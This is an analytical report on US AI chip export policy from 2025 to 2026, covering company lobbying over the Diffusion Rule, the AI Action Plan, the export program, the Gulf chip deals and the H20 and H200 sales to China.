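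Microsoft most clearly separated the rule's country tiers and chip caps from its security conditions. In its February 27 post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, the company asked the government to end the caps and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. But it wanted to keep the requirement for certified, secure data centers and the restrictions on how customers use AI, and it asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to carry them out. Those conditions resemble the licensing of AI data centers that Microsoft had proposed in 2023, and Microsoft could afford to comply with either more easily than small competitors could.

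Microsoft's main complaint was that customers in places like Poland, where it had just announced a $700 million expansion, no longer trusted that they could buy enough computing power in the future. It also wrote that a solid majority of its computing power would stay in the United States, so the 50% limit would not have affected it, and it had more reason to worry about the 25% and 7% limits.

Amazon's and Google's positions are harder to determine, but both companies belong to a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA (2025) warned that the rule would significantly affect American companies' ability to install advanced chips in data centers abroad. The group had also joined four other associations in a letter of concern to the Biden administration in December.

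### Anthropic's defense and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and make parts of it stricter. In its April 29 filing, it argued that American chips were already scarce, so every large cluster built abroad would mean less computing power at home. It also feared that cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw AI data centers overseas, as had happened with solar panel and battery production. It wanted the rule to stay in force while the government considered changes, because Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

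Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended letting middle-tier countries with good data center security get more chips through agreements with the US government, lowering the 1,700-chip limit for purchases without a license, and giving BIS more money for enforcement. The first and third recommendations are close to Microsoft's position, although Anthropic wanted to keep the caps.

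Oracle's Glueck had called the small-purchase exemption in the draft almost meaningless because its limits were so low, while Anthropic feared that smugglers would make repeated purchases just under the limit. The regulation already guarded against repeated purchases from a single company by counting everything that a buyer and its parent company received in a year toward the limit. Sellers also had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of roughly 200 H100s or more. A smuggler could still have evaded the limit by buying through several shell companies that appeared unrelated.

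The evidence on smuggling in Anthropic's filing was uneven. It mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy belly and others who packed graphics chips with live lobsters, but according to its footnote, the hidden processors were Intel models for ordinary computers. It also cited a South Korean case involving 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. These can't have been H100s, which cost more than $23,000 each by Anthropic's figures. A more relevant example was a $390 million fraud case in Singapore over servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic said were meant for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

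Nvidia attacked Anthropic's weakest examples of chip smuggling, which involved fake baby bumps and live lobsters. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reported that an Nvidia spokesperson ridiculed these stories and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic answered that national security was more important than any company's interest and that smuggling through shell companies was well documented. Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips abroad, while Anthropic rents them from American cloud providers and would benefit if more of them stayed in the United States.

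| Company or group | Caps and country tiers | Security conditions on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against, as part of the whole rule | Against, as part of the whole rule |
| Glueck, for Oracle | Against | Against FedRAMP High; open to rules for very large sites |
| Microsoft | Against | In favor |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Against | Objected to licensing in general |
| CCIA, a group that includes Amazon and Google | Against | No separate position in its statement |
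| Anthropic | In favor, with more chips for countries that sign agreements | In favor |

### The Senate hearing and the end of the rule

On May 8, 2025, a week before the deadline, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Microsoft president Brad Smith, AMD chief executive Lisa Su, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said Trump had confirmed he would rescind the rule, according to TechTarget. Cruz argued that the rule would have crippled American companies' ability to sell AI abroad and handed important markets to China.

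Smith told the senators that the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Su went beyond the Diffusion Rule and suggested rethinking export controls more broadly. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO Lisa Su calls for a balance between export controls* reported that AMD had just taken an $800 million inventory charge because of earlier controls and expected them to cause total losses of $1.5 billion. Su wanted to balance national security with the widest possible adoption of American technology. Her position was milder than Nvidia's because she accepted that some controls are necessary.

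BIS announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026.

The bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had made the first two complaints in January and Microsoft the third in February. Microsoft had also asked for a simpler rule, and the administration promised "much simpler" guidance, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

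This doesn't prove that the companies persuaded the government. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, before most of them had filed anything, and the companies also borrowed from the government. Microsoft, for example, opened its post by praising a speech in which Vice President Vance had called for lighter regulation and more exports of American AI.

The decision was closer to what Nvidia wanted than to what Microsoft had asked for. BIS dropped both the caps and the binding security conditions, and on the same day issued guidance about warning signs in chip sales and AI training for Chinese companies. Some in Congress wanted to save part of the old rule. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce asking that its replacement encourage companies to keep most of their computing power for training frontier models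 in the United States. They also asked for strong security requirements for overseas data centers.

### Would capped countries have turned to China?

Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Oracle and Microsoft compared this to telecommunications, where Huawei had won much of the world market with cheap equipment. Nolan reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Huawei was already expanding its efforts to build AI data centers in other countries.

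Glueck explained that weaker chips could compete because AI work divides easily among many chips, so a buyer can make up for poor performance by using more of them. According to figures in Anthropic's filing, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a buyer would need a little over three to match one Nvidia GB200. Together they would use about 2,400 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200, which a country with cheap electricity might accept.

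But Huawei could not make enough chips to replace American ones across the middle tier, though it could probably have supplied a few prominent projects abroad. US officials estimated that it could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If all of them were 910Cs, their combined TPP would be about 2.5 billion, roughly the combined caps of three middle-tier countries. Exporting them all would have left none for China, where demand was high. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million Nvidia H20s before the Trump administration restricted that chip.

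Anthropic had an interest in making Chinese chips look bad, but others reached similar conclusions. Steptoe estimated that China's best chip was four years behind American chips and that China had about a tenth of the total US computing capacity. The Institute for Progress's estimate of China's AI chip output in 2025 is even lower. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025) quoted Xi Jinping's admission that China lacked key core technologies.

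The shortage continued past 2025. According to Voronoi's figures, Nvidia and Google dominated shipments at the end of that year, and Huawei was still making far fewer chips than Nvidia in late 2026. This suggests that China could not have filled the gap during the three years the caps were meant to cover, though the evidence is indirect because the caps never took effect and middle-tier countries could keep buying American chips.

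Glueck also worried that, in the longer term, unmet demand from capped countries would bring Chinese chipmakers money that Beijing would otherwise have to provide in subsidies. But Huawei already had more demand than it could meet. Manufacturing constraints limited its output, particularly the lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which foreign orders would not have supplied. Over a decade, the extra income might help Chinese companies develop their own machines, though nobody can say how much.

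Defenders of the rule also disputed the claim that it would give away American sales. If chips were as scarce as Anthropic described, Nvidia could sell other customers the chips that Poland was not allowed to buy. This argument is weaker for Microsoft, which would lose Polish customers even if Nvidia lost nothing. The conditions for approved data centers gave foreign companies another reason to avoid Chinese suppliers, but only if they had some hope of qualifying. An operator that wanted hundreds of thousands of American chips had to stop depending on advanced Chinese ones.

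Some defenders of the rule were willing to give up most of the caps. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended making small purchases easy and keeping similar limits only for countries that could overtake the United States in AI. It named the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These changes would have addressed Microsoft's complaint about how the rule treated Switzerland and Poland, but not its wish to expand in the Gulf.

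The companies' argument is more convincing as a warning about trust. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that middle-tier countries might move away from the United States gradually rather than break with it suddenly. A government that resents its ranking can respond without a Huawei data center, by funding its own chip designers or writing its next cloud contract so that it no longer depends on one American supplier.

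## The AI Action Plan and government promotion of AI exports

Before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the White House asked the public what American AI policy should look like instead. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, took comments on a future "AI Action Plan" from February 6 to March 15, 2025. NITRD, the federal research coordination office that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses. The consultation let AI companies propose policies they wanted as well as criticize Biden's rules.

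The AI Action Plan that followed in July promised government help for companies selling American AI abroad and tighter enforcement of the controls on China. In the Gulf, where demand for chips was especially large, the administration negotiated access one deal at a time.

### Which countries could buy chips

OpenAI (2025) wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but change which countries belonged in them. The top tier would be open to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a fairly low risk of diversion. The middle tier would include only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China and its allies, with a clear route out. China and a few countries aligned with it would stay in the bottom tier. OpenAI also asked the government to abolish the caps on how much computing power a country could import.

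Using terms from business plans, OpenAI defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries that would prefer to build on American technology. It argued that export policy should bring as many countries as possible into the serviceable market. OpenAI did not explain where a country belonged if it had no record of smuggling but gave its citizens few freedoms. This omission became relevant about ten weeks later, when OpenAI announced a large data center project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

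Anthropic (2025) wanted tighter limits, under which countries at high risk of chip smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. These countries would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. The Diffusion Rule let approved data center operators exceed a country's cap without such an agreement. Anthropic's proposal would not have allowed this in the riskiest countries.

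The two developers were much closer on China. Anthropic asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay just within the existing controls. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Generating text takes up much of the computing in reinforcement learning, because the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. OpenAI did not name a chip but suggested extending the controls to advanced chips needed for reinforcement learning and for running models on a large scale, which would probably have covered the H20.

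Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for "balanced" controls and complained that the Diffusion Rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. Google supported the rule's security goals and took no position on individual chips. It promised a fuller analysis by May 15, but BIS announced the end of the rule on May 13.

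Microsoft had already asked in February for the caps to end. It also wanted more countries in the top tier, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). In its January statement against the rule, NVIDIA praised the first Trump administration for letting industry compete and win on merit, and argued that the government had been wise not to dictate how companies design and sell mainstream computers.

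### Security conditions and enforcement

OpenAI objected to caps but proposed conditions on the data centers themselves. It suggested that operators in top-tier countries should have no ties to the military or intelligence services of bottom-tier countries and should not use Chinese equipment such as Huawei's Ascend chips. A company based in a top-tier country would have to control the site, and the operator would have to protect model weights and vet its staff. These conditions closely resemble the ones BIS had written for approved operators.

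Buyers in middle-tier countries would need extra corporate safeguards and technical protections against diversion. OpenAI asked the government to help companies develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are features built into a chip that can, for example, help establish where it is or limit what it does.

OpenAI's cloud providers would have paid most of the cost of meeting these conditions, because they would have had to secure the buildings. OpenAI could have run its models in more countries.

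Microsoft had another reason for wanting to keep data center certification, one that supports checking customers as well as facilities. According to Meyer, it warned that Chinese companies could access powerful chips through a gray market of small data center providers in Asia and the Middle East that do little to check who is renting their servers.

Anthropic's security proposals focused on the theft of models. Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model gets the product of an enormous amount of restricted computing power without buying any chips. Anthropic therefore asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to write security standards for AI clusters and for technology that keeps weights encrypted while a chip is processing them. It also warned that authoritarian governments were trying to attract American AI companies with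 cheap energy, and cited reports about data centers in the Middle East.

Google preferred that the United States work with aligned countries to develop security protocols for frontier models, and it proposed no particular conditions for foreign data centers. Each government would test the most capable models made by its own companies, and other countries would accept the results.

The companies agreed most easily on better enforcement. Anthropic and Microsoft wanted more resources for the Commerce Department. Google wanted BIS to use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers, and paired this with a request for faster licensing. None of them would have had to pay for these measures directly, and all of them lose something when smugglers undercut the legal market or a competitor gets restricted chips.

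### Controls on model weights

The Diffusion Rule had restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, and companies disagreed about whether to keep this restriction. Anthropic supported restricting certain weights. OpenAI was lukewarm, writing that controls on weights, "if any", should not hold back the use of American models abroad.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that most of Meta's submission defended open models, such as its own Llama models, which anyone can download. Meta argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the AI race and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer objected that Meta had not mentioned that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

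Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that IBM and Mozilla took positions similar to Meta's. IBM wanted export controls to focus on hardware and leave out model weights, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called controls on open models heavy-handed. Both were worried about future rules, because the Diffusion Rule had exempted weights that anyone could download. Each company's position also closely matches its business. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps the weights to itself, so an export control on weights would hurt it far less than it would hurt Meta.

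### Help with selling abroad

OpenAI and Google both asked for "commercial diplomacy", meaning that American officials should help American companies win foreign business. Google wanted the State and Commerce departments to have more resources for promoting exports of digital goods and services, including AI, and for opposing foreign rules that shut them out. OpenAI went further, proposing that the United States coordinate bans on Huawei chips around the world and form a "Compact for AI" in which allies would get easier access to capital and supply chains and would accept common standards for protecting data centers. This exchange of support for security conditions is the March proposal closest to the export program that the government later set up.

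Amazon's and Microsoft's submissions were mainly about domestic development. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists Amazon's requests as energy projects, worker training, more AI in federal agencies, and international standards that would let a product work under many countries' rules. Axios described Microsoft's requests similarly, including faster data center permits and a stronger electric grid. Microsoft had made its case on exports in February, when it also told the administration that the Diffusion Rule would undermine its effort to reduce the trade deficit.

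| Company | Export controls | Security of data centers abroad | Promotion of American technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep the tiers, end the caps, widen controls on China | In favor, with more conditions in risky countries | Commercial diplomacy and a compact among allies |
| Anthropic | Restrict the H20 and require agreements for large sites | In favor, with new standards from NIST | No program proposed among its export measures |
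| Google | "Balanced" controls with less burden on cloud providers | International protocols for frontier models | More government support for digital exports |
| Microsoft, mainly in February | End the caps | Keep certified, secure data centers | Presented exports as a way to cut the trade deficit |
| Amazon | No request in the press summary | No request in the press summary | International standards |
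| Meta | No controls on open models | No request in the press accounts | Open models as a way to set the world's standard |
| Nvidia, in January | Against the Diffusion Rule | Against, as part of the whole rule | Let industry compete |

### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, together with three executive orders. *AI in every home*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), points out that the orders bind federal agencies but the plan does not. The plan makes recommendations, which agencies can carry out at their own pace or not at all.

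The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to finished applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and other agencies would help the chosen groups close their deals. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* notes that the administration wanted to keep other countries from turning to America's rivals. Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia had made the same argument against the Diffusion Rule.

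The chapter then turned to enforcement. The White House recommended that agencies:

- explore location verification, in which a chip's own features help confirm that it is not in a forbidden country, a method that Nvidia and Congress later fought over;
- bring intelligence agencies into the search for diverted chips, and check more often on buyers in countries where diversion is likely;
- restrict the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves;
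- press allies to adopt matching controls, with tariffs and American export rules as possible penalties for those that sold China what American companies could not.

These recommendations would put new demands on chipmakers and their customers, so the plan did more than deregulate. The administration dropped limits on how many chips friendly countries could buy, but it also looked for better ways to find out where the chips went.

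Several of the companies' March requests have counterparts in the plan. It includes commercial diplomacy, which Google and OpenAI had requested, and stronger enforcement, which Google and Anthropic had requested. Microsoft and OpenAI had wanted secure data centers, and the plan limited federal help to deals that met American-approved security requirements, though it did not specify them. Meta got encouragement for open models and no new control on model weights. The plan also includes location verification, which resembles the hardware-enabled mechanisms that had interested OpenAI.

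The plan left out other requests. It did not restore the three tiers that OpenAI wanted to revise. It did not set a chip threshold, at 50,000 or any other number, above which a country had to sign an agreement. It also did not call for restricting the H20, which Nvidia had said a week earlier the administration would let it sell to China again. The White House did not coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips, though BIS had warned in May that using the company's Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

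Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claims that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's submission, and adds that strict export controls remain a crucial next step. Amazon welcomed the plan, saying it closely aligned with the company's own investments. Neither statement is good evidence that the company influenced the plan. The government received more than 10,000 responses, so almost any plan would have matched some of them. The companies had also written their submissions to please a government whose views they already knew. OpenAI put a sentence from Trump's January order on AI at the top of its letter, and Google quoted Vice President Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle".

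The administration adopted almost none of Anthropic's main proposals on chips, which would have reduced sales, but it was receptive to enforcement that did not restrict legal sales. The administration's own priorities could explain this pattern at least as well as lobbying by Nvidia.

### How an export package works

Executive Order 14320, issued the same day, was binding. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Any industry-led consortium can propose an export package, and Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the president's science office.

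A proposal must cover what the order calls the full stack. In Steptoe's summary, this means hardware such as chips and servers, software such as AI models and security systems, technology for preparing and labeling data, and services such as cloud computing and networking. The order also asks for AI applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming. The consortium must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal support it wants.

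Suppose that an American cloud provider, a chip designer, an AI developer and a company that makes hospital software want to sell to Kenya. They would apply together and describe, for example, a data center in Nairobi that the cloud provider runs and a Kenyan investor partly owns. If the Commerce Department selected them, their offer would become a "priority AI export package" with priority access to federal financing, and American diplomats would help promote it.

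Selection does not replace an export license. The order requires every package to comply with export controls, limits on American investment in foreign technology, and the government's policies on who may use the products. The licensing rules of October 2023 still applied after the Diffusion Rule was dropped. They generally let a seller send H100s to an ordinary buyer in Kenya, Poland or India without a license, but required one for Saudi Arabia or the UAE. A consortium could therefore win Commerce's backing for a project in the Gulf and still have to wait for BIS to approve the chips.

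Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Seeks Public Input on the American AI Exports Program* lists the kinds of support under discussion. The government could make direct loans, or guarantee loans and repay the lender if the buyer does not. It could also offer political risk insurance, which can cover investors if a foreign government seizes their data center. It might buy a share in a project or pay for technical assistance. The money would come from existing bodies, mainly the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies under the secretary of state, coordinates these bodies. Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025) also describes this role.

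"Priority access" does not guarantee support. Each agency still has to find that a project meets the agency's legal requirements, and the order did not set aside a fixed sum. Cheap loans also matter far more to Kenya than to Abu Dhabi, which has plenty of money and mainly needs permission to buy chips.

The program controls access to computing power less strictly than the Diffusion Rule. The government can attach security conditions to its loans and diplomatic support, but a company that doesn't need that support can sell outside the program and follow only the ordinary export rules. The conditions will most affect projects that could not go ahead without federal money.

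### Does a package need every layer?

Commerce launched the program in October 2025 by requesting public comments rather than proposals. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) accepted them until November 28 on the technology stack, consortium membership, foreign markets, business models, federal support, national security rules and proposal evaluation. Winston & Strawn counted 28 questions in the notice. Several returned to disagreements from March, and the answers would determine which companies could lead a consortium.

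A rule that a package must contain every layer would help the hyperscalers. Google designs its own chips and has a cloud service, leading models and a large range of applications. Amazon and Microsoft can also supply most of the layers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have models but depend on other companies for data centers, and a firm that makes only medical software would need partners for nearly everything. A looser rule would let such companies sell abroad without first negotiating a place in another company's package.

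Commerce could still have good reasons for wanting complete packages. Huawei can offer a foreign government chips, servers, network equipment and cloud services in one contract, and a ministry with few engineers may prefer a single supplier that is responsible if something breaks. The approach makes less sense for a country like France, which has its own AI developers and only wants the chips. In March, Google had urged the government to fight anticompetitive bundling in federal software purchases. A foreign buyer who must take an American model to get American chips could make the same complaint.

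No package can be wholly American, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the order only requires a consortium to describe how much of its hardware comes from American factories. It's harder to decide whether a foreign company may own the data center or supply one of the models. OpenAI's March conditions would have allowed foreign owners from top-tier countries. Baker McKenzie notes that Commerce also asked how the program could reduce dependence on AI from "countries of concern" such as China, which suggests that officials worried more about Chinese components than about European or Japanese ones.

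In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the administration announced a National Champions Initiative to include leading AI companies from partner countries in the American packages. This addressed some of the objections that buying the packages would force countries to give up on their own industries.

It is unclear how much the export program had financed or delivered by December 2026. The best-documented large deals of the period came from direct talks with two Gulf governments, and those talks began before the program existed.

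### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE the same week BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. Both countries still needed licenses for advanced chips under the older rules, so their governments had a strong reason to negotiate with Washington. They could offer to invest in the United States and distance themselves from China in return for approval.

In Saudi Arabia the main buyer was Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just launched. Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips in a first phase and several hundred thousand over five years. AMD agreed to provide 500 megawatts of computing capacity with Humain over the same period. Amazon's cloud division and Humain announced plans to invest more than $5 billion.

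The UAE agreement was larger and centered on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate data centers there. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined G42 in the first project, a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, and planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported that under preliminary terms the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country.

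The two figures for the UAE are consistent with each other. If cooling and other equipment doubled the GB200's 1,200 watts, five gigawatts could run

5,000,000,000 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 2.1 million

chips, or a little over four years of imports at the reported rate.

The difference from the Diffusion Rule is easiest to see in total processing performance. With the GB200's TPP of about 40,000 as a cautious estimate, one year's imports would come to

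500,000 × 40,000 = 20 billion

which is about 25 times what the rule would have allowed the whole country under its ordinary cap for three years. That comparison exaggerates the change, because chips for approved American operators would not have counted toward the cap. G42's share is a fairer test. Its 100,000 chips a year would have a TPP of 4 billion, so G42 would have passed the rule's 2027 limit for a single nationally approved company, 5.06 billion, during the second year.

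Officials published only part of the security terms. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. American companies would run the cloud services on the campus. The UAE also agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. This commitment addresses the worry that the best clusters would move abroad more than the worry about smuggling.

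### From announcements to licenses

Chips moved much more slowly than the announcements suggested, because BIS still had to license them. Microsoft received the first such licenses for the UAE under Trump in September 2025. They allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the form of GB300s. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992. If Microsoft's equivalence follows TPP, the licenses covered about

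60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 19,000

H100s. Microsoft, which had invested $1.5 billion in G42 the year before, described the safeguards behind the licenses as stringent and substantially updated.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS would monitor them. At a TPP of 40,000 per chip, each company's allowance equals about 88,000 H100s, roughly a third of what G42 had reportedly hoped to receive every year.

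| Agreement or license | Recipient | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's first phase in Saudi Arabia, May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 GB300s | Company announcement |
| Preliminary UAE terms, May 2025 | American companies and G42 | Up to 500,000 a year | Press report |
| Licenses of September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed |
| Authorizations of November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Authorized |

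Microsoft had asked in February for strict security conditions and no fixed cap, and the licenses gave it roughly that. OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with its March submission, in which it sought uncapped access for countries that used AI to promote their citizens' freedoms, but the UAE is a monarchy without competitive national elections. OpenAI could answer that its submission allowed exports even to middle-tier countries if the operator met extra conditions, and that American management of the site is such a condition.

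In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei continued to oppose large training clusters in the Middle East but wrote that the company would seek investment from the region. He acknowledged that this would enrich authoritarian governments. These positions are consistent, since an investor without control over the company can't switch off a data center or copy the model weights stored there. But they also allowed Anthropic to benefit from Gulf wealth while opposing projects that would mainly help its competitors.

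### Secrecy and the advantage of large firms

The Diffusion Rule had many faults, but it let anyone look up how many chips Poland was allowed to buy, which people outside the negotiations cannot do for the UAE. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, complained in May 2025 that it was unclear how the two Gulf governments would keep the chips away from China.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that smuggling on this scale would be easy to notice. Advanced chips come in server racks that are about eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can visit a data center and count them. Counting racks is a good check against smuggling, but it doesn't show who is using the chips over a network. Whether the Gulf agreements keep Chinese companies from renting the chips depends on customer checks whose details are mostly secret.

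American law has long protected the information in export license applications, partly because it includes business plans and customers' names. The government could still publish the security conditions it attaches to large licenses without revealing prices. BIS published such conditions for approved operators in the Diffusion Rule. Other countries would then know what they had to do to get the same treatment.

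Negotiated access also favors companies with political contacts and money. Microsoft's president can meet ministers in Abu Dhabi and cabinet secretaries in Washington, and the company can pay for years of legal work before a data center earns any revenue. A small cloud provider would find a published rule easier to use, even a strict one. The export program also favors well-funded companies, since only a consortium with a great deal of capital can offer every layer of the AI stack at once.

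The administration says small companies can join a consortium led by a larger one. Executive Order 14320 also directs officials to work with the Small Business Administration on steering investment to small American AI companies. A medical software company could use a place in an export package to reach markets it would never reach alone. But it would have little bargaining power, because it would have few other ways into the program and the cloud provider leading the consortium could usually find another software company.

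## Chip sales to China, location checks and priority for American buyers

Nvidia, Microsoft and the trade group that represents Amazon and Google all wanted to end the Diffusion Rule's caps on chip exports. Once the caps were gone, technology companies disagreed about sales to China, chips that report their location, and who should get scarce chips first. In these disagreements, Nvidia opposed Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers.

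### The H20 and a 15% share for the government

The H20, Nvidia's reduced chip for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

148 × 16 = 2,368

or about 15% of the H100's. Its strength in generating text comes from memory that is faster than the H100's.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses to sell their reduced-performance chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20s it had made or ordered and could no longer sell. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August Trump confirmed that both companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in return for licenses.

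Payment was an odd condition for a national security license, since it does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. Nvidia told investors in late August that the government had not yet published a regulation to carry out the arrangement.

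Chinese officials discouraged local companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The opening for the H200

Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026, BIS then agreed to review applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia's newer GB200 is excluded because its TPP is about 40,000.

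The policy came with several conditions:

- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The seller had to show that American customers could get enough of the same chip, and that production for China would not take factory capacity away from American orders.
- China could receive no more than half the volume of a chip that the seller had supplied to American customers.
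- The Chinese buyer had to have procedures for screening its own customers.

The government also found a different way to collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the arrangement imposed a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, although these chips have little other reason to pass through the United States.

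The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That many chips would give one company a TPP of 1.58 billion, as much as the Diffusion Rule's doubled cap for a middle-tier country.

Few of these chips reached mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which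 restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. It let in the first deliveries in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 and was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that on the same day Nvidia set up a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk.

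The press figures on deliveries are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. AsiaOne, which carried a Reuters report, put about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong and about 10,000 each in the hands of several large Chinese internet companies. If an H200 costs at least as much as the $23,000 that Anthropic gave for an H100, the chips in Hong Kong alone are worth

600,000 × $23,000 = $13.8 billion

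or nearly six times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Decision to allow sales | July 2025 | December 2025, with a new licensing policy in January 2026 |
| Government's share | 15% of revenue | 25% tariff |
| Main obstacle after approval | Chinese pressure on buyers | Chinese import restrictions |
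| Result | About $50 million in sales in the quarter to October 2025 | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, then a halt |

### The case for selling and the case against

Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so Nvidia's sales in China keep Chinese developers dependent on an American product. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets those developers' money and their help improving its software. AMD's Lisa Su remained more accommodating than Huang and said AMD was prepared to pay the 15%.

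Anthropic thought chips were the one thing China's AI developers could not easily get elsewhere. In March 2025 it asked the government to restrict the H20, and it criticized the decision in July to allow sales again. In January 2026 Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overdone, since buyers would use most H200s for things like shopping recommendations and chatbots. But the same chips can train a frontier model, and an export license can do little to control what a buyer runs on them a year later.

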